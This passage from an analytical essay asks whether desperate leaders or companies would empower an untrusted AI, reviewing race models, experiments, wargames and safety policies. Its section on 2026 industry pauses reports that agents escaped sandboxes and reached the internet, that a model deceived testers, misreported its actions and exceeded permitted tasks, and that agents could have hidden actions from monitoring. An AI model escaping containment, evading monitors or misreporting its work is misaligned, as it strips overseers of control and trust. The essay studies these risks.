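*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* did test choices that harm other people. Players in small artificial societies were more likely to steal from each other when their resources were below the threshold, and the stealing reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. This is closer to the president's choice than a private bet, but the players were relatively well-off and educated, and they could lose at most a small cash bonus. The researchers argue that finding this effect even in a brief game makes it more plausible that desperation causes stealing in real societies. That is reasonable for theft, but people willing to take a stranger's bonus might still refuse to risk someone's life.

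### Patients choosing a hopeful treatment

Seriously ill people face stakes much closer to the president's. The economist Darius Lakdawalla and his colleagues reported in 2012 that 77 percent of the cancer patients they surveyed preferred a "hopeful gamble" to a "safe bet". Average survival was similar for both treatments, but the gamble gave a better chance of living much longer.

A patient who wants to see her daughter finish school could rationally prefer the gamble if the safe treatment would almost certainly not keep her alive that long. Or she might prefer it because she is comparing both treatments with the long life she used to expect. We can't tell from the percentage alone which explanation is right, or even whether illness caused the preference, since healthy people might answer the same way.

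The choice was hypothetical, and a patient who gambled gave up little because average survival was similar either way. The president, by contrast, might accept an AI that made her expected position worse. A patient also risks mainly her own life, so the survey can't show how many people would gamble if strangers might die.

### Predicting what a leader will do

A leader may have a calculated reason to gamble, a psychological pull towards it, or both. The table applies these two explanations to three invented leaders who are deciding whether to empower an untrusted AI.

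| Leader | Does the lottery model favour the gamble? | Would recent losses add a pull towards it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has just lost two provinces but can retire safely | Only if the odds are good | Yes |
| Rebel commander who has expected to die for years | Yes, if betrayal would be no worse than death | Probably little |
| President whose sudden defeat will lead to her execution | Yes, if betrayal would be no worse than execution | Yes |

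The difference matters most for the leader who has lost two provinces. The historical record suggests that few defeated leaders are killed, but nearly all have lost something they valued. If losses alone made people reckless, far more leaders might accept an untrusted AI than the lottery model predicts. The experiments only modestly support the idea that losses alone make people reckless, because the break-even effect depends on the kind of bet and the replication of Imas's experiment found no rise in betting after paper losses.

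The explanations also differ on what would change a leader's mind. A calculating president should respond to a credible offer of exile, because it improves her default outcome. One who can't accept her losses may reject the same offer because she compares it with the office she is losing. Letting her keep her title or some of her property might help, as might giving her time to get used to the idea of leaving. Better evidence that the AI was dangerous should also influence a calculating leader with somewhere to go, but it would do less to restrain one determined to get everything back.

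Fear of death could make reference points less important. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1984 that people think in gains and losses when outcomes are relatively small. Someone facing execution may think mainly about whether she will live, which is closer to the lottery model or the desperation threshold. Those models give more reason to expect her to gamble than experiments with students and small bets do. Experiments that simulate AI races include the technology, but their players are in no danger either.

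## Models, experiments and wargames of AI races

The president would be enlisting an AI that someone else has already built. Researchers have more often studied an earlier decision, which is how much safety companies or states should give up for speed when they race to build a powerful AI. Whoever is behind in such a race has a choice like hers. They can accept defeat, or cut corners on a system that might then cause a disaster.

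Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability, the speed at which it could work if it ignored safety. It then picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

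In the model, the value of losing depends on a parameter called enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model, giving the value of losing as (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the winner's safety.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, so it will overtake if

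*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

or, after rearranging, if *es* > Δ. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its own safety down to Δ/*e*, unless its lead is larger than *e*, in which case it can be completely safe. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the bottom row, the closest the model comes to representing ruin, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up. It should therefore accept any chance of disaster short of certainty if that would let it win, just as the president facing execution should accept any odds. But in this model the runner-up still loses. Its willingness to drop all precautions forces the leader to drop most of its own, and any disaster comes from the leader's AI.

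A runner-up therefore takes more risk when it is close behind and dreads losing. If the leader is far enough ahead, catching up would require such deep cuts to safety that the runner-up would rather lose. The lead needed for this depends on enmity. With an enmity of 0.2, the runner-up gives up when the lead reaches 0.2, but with an enmity of 1, it gives up only when it could not win even with no safety at all.

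The leader's carelessness also makes losing worse. With an enmity of 0.4, losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth 0.6, but losing to one with a safety level of 0.5 is worth only 0.3, because the rival's AI may cause a disaster. Similarly, if the president's enemy is about to put its army under an untrusted AI, surrendering would not protect her people from a betrayal by that AI.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, and *μ* is no greater than *e*, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is

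1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1))

With *μ* at 0.5 and enmity at 1, this gives 83 percent for two teams and 92 percent for five. *Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other. This is a reason to be cautious about letting rivals inspect each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. However, the model leaves out one of the main uses of inspection, checking that everyone is keeping an agreement.

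### Making defeat less terrible

Bova and his co-authors examine a "windfall clause" as one way to reduce the pressure on the runner-up. Every team promises in advance to give a share of its profits to good causes if it wins. Losing then matters less, because part of the prize goes to something the losers value too.

If the teams in the bottom row of the table pledged half the prize to causes they regard as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity would fall from 1 to about 0.56, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues found that companies would gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race was more dangerous.

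They acknowledge that a company with such large profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. An AI that had won the president's war for her might be able to do the same. Sharing profits would also be little help to a leader whose rival intends to hang her.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of model to study which habits spread when teams copy whoever is doing best. Some teams always follow safety precautions and others never do. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is within reach, carelessness spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78 percent. All the teams would be better off with precautions once that chance passed 33 percent, so between 33 and about 78 percent they end up taking risks that hurt them all.

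When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, carelessness is best for the teams as a group, but only because the model leaves out harm to everyone else. Careless teams lose their winnings in a disaster, and outsiders lose nothing. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that carelessness spread much less when a few teams had many more connections than the rest. But each team follows one fixed policy, so the model can't show what a team does when it starts to lose.

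### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments on contests have often found that people take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, though the results depend on the rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether the same happens in a game about AI.

Participants played online in pairs, each representing a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

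The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or each got 50 if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The table shows a player's expected earnings from a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

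| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, against always Safe | Always Safe, against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a single Unsafe choice beats an opponent who always plays Safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even when the maximum is 90 percent. So each player is strongly tempted to choose Unsafe once, and the other has a reason to respond.

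Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how often people chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

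The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people did respond to a very low risk, but the groups differed in other ways. About 69 percent of people in the low-risk group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those facing a 60 percent risk. After the analysis accounted for nationality, age and other characteristics, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

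The claim in the paper's title comes from further analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included the participant's first-round choice, and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that did not separate these situations also linked being ahead to choosing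 Unsafe, but not significantly.

These results may understate the effect of falling behind. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like to take risks tend to end up in the lead. That could hide a tendency for the same person to take more risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates are associations and don't show that one choice caused the next. An experiment could settle this by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

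### Losers who risked nothing

Even a strong result would have been hard to apply to the president, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player certain to lose therefore risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, and earned 1.4 units more each round by doing so, whatever the opponent did.

Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent always chooses Unsafe. A participant who also always chooses Unsafe ties and earns about 7 units on average, accounting for the likely setback. A participant who chooses Unsafe in eight rounds and Safe in one loses by half a step but earns 16.6 units with no risk. So a participant who was behind and kept choosing Unsafe might have been making a desperate attempt to win, or just collecting the extra money.

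The president's gamble has a different structure, because the AI could betray her whether or not it wins the war. Participants also had far less at stake than she does, since they received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5. The experiment provides some evidence that one side's recklessness encourages the other's, but very little evidence that facing ruin encourages recklessness.

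### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

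GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it did not play like a typical group of people. The researchers sorted the races by eleven common patterns of play. The human participants produced all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. An average from simulated players is therefore a poor guide to what a group of human leaders would do.

The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the researchers told it to play as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably has the same cause as the problem in the human data, which is that the players who choose Unsafe more often are the ones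 who end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

Changing the executive's attitude in the instructions from the most cautious to the most daring had a far larger effect, raising Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A leader who asks such a model whether to gamble may therefore get an answer that mainly reflects the attitude her staff wrote into its instructions.

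It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. It chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story the researchers told around the same rules. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, but sensible-looking choices alone do not show that they do.

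### What losing teams did in a wargame

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about the race to build AI that could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice, and a final roll helps decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

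*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. For example, China and a Chinese company might discover that an American company was close to success and launch a joint cyber operation to halt or steal its work. Players also engaged in military conflict, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

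Attacking the leader in an AI race and enlisting an untrusted AI can both be gambles for resurrection. But an attack, though it may start a wider war, aims to prevent anyone from having the dangerous system. The losing side can attack only while it still has the weapons to do so. A government in second place may have plenty of missiles and several years to use them, whereas the president's enemies are already close to her capital.

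These attacks resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to keep rival states in check. In the games, though, the leader often raced ahead despite expecting an attack. The facilitators report that fighting never improved the ending. It could destroy data centres and safety research, and it gave everyone a strong reason to deploy their AI quickly. Sabotage meant to prevent a rival from making a reckless decision could therefore provoke one.

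Stealing AI research sometimes brought the losing side closer to the president's choice. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc with weaker AI could try to steal the leader's research. Sometimes both sides then deployed their own systems in the final turn, which could lead to disaster if either system was unsafe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a team may not have time to adapt safety research that was designed for a different system. A government using a stolen AI on the last turn would have had little chance to check it.

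Even so, none of their twelve recurring patterns involves a losing government handing command of its forces to an AI it distrusts. In most cases the players tried to control a powerful system themselves. They accepted some risk that it would be unsafe, but no AI with its own aims was bargaining with them for power.

Most worryingly, no team, not even one about to succeed, ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew a lot about the danger, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. If teams in the lead would not wait either, the prospect of ruin alone can't explain their behaviour. They may have been driven more by fear of being overtaken, or simply by knowing that the game was about to end and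 a disaster would not harm the players.

The evidence is also quite informal. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and regularly compared notes, so they are not independent witnesses. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory. "Quite a few" could mean six games or 20. The study also doesn't compare losing teams with similar teams that weren't losing.

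### Guaranteeing the loser's survival

The facilitators' view fits the race model well. They think a government in second place is likely to feel justified in attacking, because a rival with the most advanced AI could threaten its existence. The best endings usually required an agreement that whoever won would leave the other side's system of government alone. Such an agreement lowers enmity, because a government could then lose the race and still survive.

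Two other observations by the facilitators suggest these agreements would be fragile. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually broke it in secret. Trust also tended to collapse when an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, although this partly reflects how the players chose to portray the new president.

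A wargame could test the argument from ruin more directly. The facilitator would put each team in the president's position, with a few weeks left and an AI offering to take command, and tell the players the chances of rescue and betrayal. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also receive a credible offer of exile. If those teams rejected the AI much more often than the others, it would suggest a safe way out can stop players from gambling on the AI.

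## What AI companies and states under pressure have done

The conduct of AI companies and governments at war is better evidence of how people behave under pressure than wargames are, because companies can go bankrupt and governments can fall, while wargame players know they risk nothing comparable. As of December 2026, there is no public record of a company or state making the president's bargain, but several have faced parts of her decision.

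### Why a lagging company might cut corners

Suppose a company in second place can spend a year testing its next model or launch it early without the tests. If it runs the tests, it will stay second and its shares will be worth $1 billion. If it launches early, it has a 30 percent chance of coming first, which would make its shares worth $20 billion. It also has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that bankrupts it and does $200 billion of damage to other people. Otherwise it stays second.

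Rushing is worth $6.6 billion to the owners on average, because limited liability caps their losses. It also costs everyone else about $20 billion on average. A company that would come first even after a year of tests should not rush, since it would gain nothing and risk losing $20 billion.

A company that falls behind may decline quickly as investors hesitate to fund its next training run and its best researchers leave for a rival. If it has only six months of cash left, a safety test that takes a year will finish too late to help it.

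Safety also costs money every month. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases computing overhead by about 20 percent. If that applied to all of a company's computing, a company that spends $100 million a month on computing would spend another $20 million. It would stay profitable if its monthly profit had been $30 million, but would start losing money if its profit had been $10 million.

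However, the people who run a failing AI company may not face ruin, because skilled researchers can usually find another job. Like an offer of exile to the president, the prospect of another job gives them a reason not to empower an untrusted AI only if a disaster would eliminate that prospect.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have safety policies that account for pressure from competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards against a danger if it confirms that a rival has released a system posing that danger without comparable safeguards. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

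The last condition only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the most careless company. If a rival's safeguards blocked half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could let its own fall from blocking 90 percent to just over 50. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's system, a second system may add little danger. But if five companies each added a little, the total increase could be large.

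OpenAI wrote in its announcement that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews, which gave critics a reason to be suspicious. But OpenAI would have to disclose any use of the clause, and it does not appear to have disclosed any. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

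Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that pledge with promises that depend partly on its competitors. The new promises cover "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

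| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
| All those with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
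| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close rival that is careless about safety, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Even a delay that began while Anthropic was ahead would last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

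Anthropic argued mainly that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost quoted.

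In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also said that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The argument against stopping alone can be sound for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if only the most careful company stops, 15 percent if everyone continues and 2 percent if everyone stops. The careful company is right to continue if it cannot persuade the others to stop. But every company may believe that it is the careful one, and if they all continue for that reason, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent instead of 2.

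Critics were more concerned about what the change implied about AI companies' promises. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, though, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. A promise to pause is most useful to the public if the company makes it while secure and has to keep it when desperate.

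Anthropic's old promise may have been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in earlier versions of the policy, from the second onwards, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

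Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk, and Williams and Freund think honesty about its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. They still worry that dropping the pause makes a dangerous release more likely, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time, even if that person fears losing the company.

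Neither company was facing ruin when it wrote these clauses. The clauses are evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments well before anyone is desperate, but not of how much further a desperate company would go.

### Why the leading companies slowed down in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The following month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

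Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws, and some escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before training resumed on 1 October.

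OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. But it was better at finishing difficult work, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that safety and alignment always involved "a trade-off".

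Other companies held back too. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped its external cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. According to the news site ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

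The companies may have shown this restraint because their positions were secure. On the lottery model, a company with popular products and plenty of money has a lot to lose from a disaster and can safely wait. OpenAI already had an earlier version of Astra, so by shelving the new one it gave up an improvement rather than its whole business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could delay a model without endangering the company.

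OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures even though it did not have a secure lead over its competitors. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day the cancellation became public, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company that put speed above everything would probably have released Astra anyway.

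Incidents and public pressure better explain the timing of OpenAI's two training pauses. Both came after its agents had got past their restrictions. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. Another incident at that point might have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay would.

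OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could use outside tools or services without asking, even when this was unsafe. Customers would not want an assistant that did this and then gave an unreliable account of its work. So the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a large profit to protect strangers.

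These explanations are hard to separate because the same few companies were rich, under scrutiny and responsible for the incidents. A company that had a similar incident with three months of cash left would be a better test, but no such case is publicly known.

Like the president, OpenAI relies on AI systems whose loyalty it cannot confirm. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and depended heavily on containment instead. It took this risk without facing ruin, which suggests that ordinary competition can be enough to make people use an AI they do not fully trust.

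Unlike the president, OpenAI could still take away the AI's access, and its September pause covered internal use of its most advanced models as well as their training. But its control was less complete than it had seemed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every such weakness in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

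### AI companies that ran short of money

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a friendly chatbot called Pi, but it struggled to make money. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Microsoft also agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, which reportedly gave investors a modest profit. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

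Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, was in worse trouble. In early 2024 it was reportedly losing more than $30 million a quarter on revenue of less than $5 million, and it owed close to $100 million to suppliers. Its chief executive resigned in March, and the company cut staff. In June, new investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave its debts.

Neither company, nor any other distressed AI developer, is publicly known to have responded to its difficulties by gambling with safety, for example by skipping tests on a dangerous model or giving an AI control of the business. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI tools for making apps, became insolvent in 2025 after reports that it had greatly overstated its sales. Its case looks more like the hidden losses in banking than a gamble on dangerous technology.

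Rescue by a larger company may explain some of this. Microsoft's offer gave Inflection's founders a comfortable way out, which they might have lost if a disaster had happened first. If larger companies routinely buy failing AI developers or hire their staff, fewer of those developers will become desperate. A government that blocked such deals to protect competition would need to consider what the failing company might do instead.

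These cases can't show that distressed companies are safe. The cases are few, and the companies' models in 2024 were too weak to rescue a business by running it, let alone to seize power. A company might also have cut its safety work without anyone outside noticing. Whether distressed companies are safe will matter more if one with a far more powerful system runs short of money and can't find a buyer.

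### The Soviet Union's Perimeter system

States have sometimes delegated terrible decisions because they feared destruction. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried about a decapitating strike, in which American missiles could reach Moscow within minutes and kill them before they could order a response. The Soviet Union therefore built the Perimeter system, which began operating in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it.

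In a crisis, the leadership could switch Perimeter on. The system would look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and shaking ground, and check whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority would pass to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast orders to fire the surviving nuclear missiles.

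According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version, the original "Dead Hand", but rejected it. The final decision stayed with the officers in the bunker. They would have had orders to launch, but they would also have known that launching could not save their country and would kill millions of people elsewhere. They might have refused, like Speer in 1945, but it is impossible to know. Some accounts still describe Perimeter as automatic. It is not clear how much Russia has changed it since, although the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

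Yarynich thought Perimeter could make nuclear war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning of an attack might feel he had to fire at once or lose the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because the retaliation would come even if he died. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so Perimeter could not deter an American attack.

Perimeter shows that leaders who fear ruin may hand over a decision that endangers the whole world, and do it years in advance. It is much weaker evidence that they would trust an AI with aims of its own. Perimeter could perform only one task, and the danger was a false alarm or a faulty sensor rather than betrayal. It also could not rescue the leaders, since it mattered only once they were dead or cut off. Even then, its designers wanted a person to be able to veto it.

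### Ukraine's drones

Russian jamming has given Ukraine a practical reason to delegate some drone steering to AI. Most of Ukraine's small attack drones depend on a pilot who steers by video, and jamming can cut the signal just before the drone arrives. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target, and software can steer the last few hundred metres without a signal.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from about seven to fewer than two. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller improvement would be valuable to an outnumbered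 army. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for 2 million people who had avoided military service. Software can reduce the number of people each attack requires. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used small drone swarms more than 100 times, with software from a company called Swarmer. The drones coordinated with one another to set when each would strike. Such an attack needed three people instead of the nine otherwise needed for the same number of drones. People still chose the target area and decided whether to attack.

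This is good evidence that a country fighting for survival will give machines more to do when jamming and a lack of soldiers make the alternatives worse. But the software controls only a few drones for a few minutes. If it fails, the drones may miss their targets or kill the wrong people, but it cannot take over the army. Ukraine also has ways to resist jamming without AI, such as controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable.

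Ukraine was probably closest to the president's position in February 2022, when Russian troops were approaching Kyiv and President Volodymyr Zelensky refused an American offer to evacuate him. No AI at the time could have taken command of his forces, so we can't tell whether he would have enlisted one. By the time AI-guided drones were common, the government no longer expected to fall within days.

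The swarms suggest how a government could come to depend on AI gradually, without making a single big bargain. If an army reorganises so that three people do the work of nine, it may no longer have the other six when it wants to return to the old arrangement. Each step could be sensible and easy to reverse on its own, but after many of them a commander might be unable to fight without the software.

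## How much of the danger falls on people who did not choose it

The AI company that skipped a year of safety tests gained $6.6 billion on average and cost everyone else about $20 billion. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies keep the gains from powerful models but ignore the cost of a possible catastrophe when deciding what to release.

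In the president's case, the share of the loss that falls on others if the AI betrays her is

*L*/(*L* + *D* − *B*)

where *L* is the harm to other people and *D* − *B* is her own loss. Suppose that a betrayal would kill all 8 billion people, and that each life counts for 100. A secure leader, whose position is worth 80, would then bear one ten-billionth of the loss. A leader facing execution would bear none of it. Even if a betrayal killed only 1,000 other people, the secure leader's share would be less than 0.1 percent.

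A leader's impending ruin hardly changes how much of the danger falls on others, but it removes her own reason to avoid that danger. Airline passengers benefit from the pilot's fear of crashing, although the pilot's life is only one of perhaps 200 on board. A secure leader's fear for herself protects strangers in the same way, whether or not she cares about them. This protection is imperfect. Joe Carlsmith, who compares deploying a misaligned AI to emitting carbon in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that many people have risked their lives for power or glory.

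### What everyone else should accept

The president should gamble for her own sake if *r*(*V* − *D*) > *c*(*D* − *B*). To judge the gamble for everyone together, we also need *H*, the benefit to other people if the AI rescues her. The gamble is then acceptable if

*r*(*V* − *D* + *H*) > *c*(*D* − *B* + *L*)

Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of saving her, and betrayal would be no worse for her than execution. For her own sake, she should accept any chance of betrayal up to 90 percent. The table shows the highest chance of betrayal that would be acceptable when everyone's interests are counted together.

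| Additional deaths if the AI betrays her | If the enemy would kill only her | If the enemy would also massacre 10 million citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
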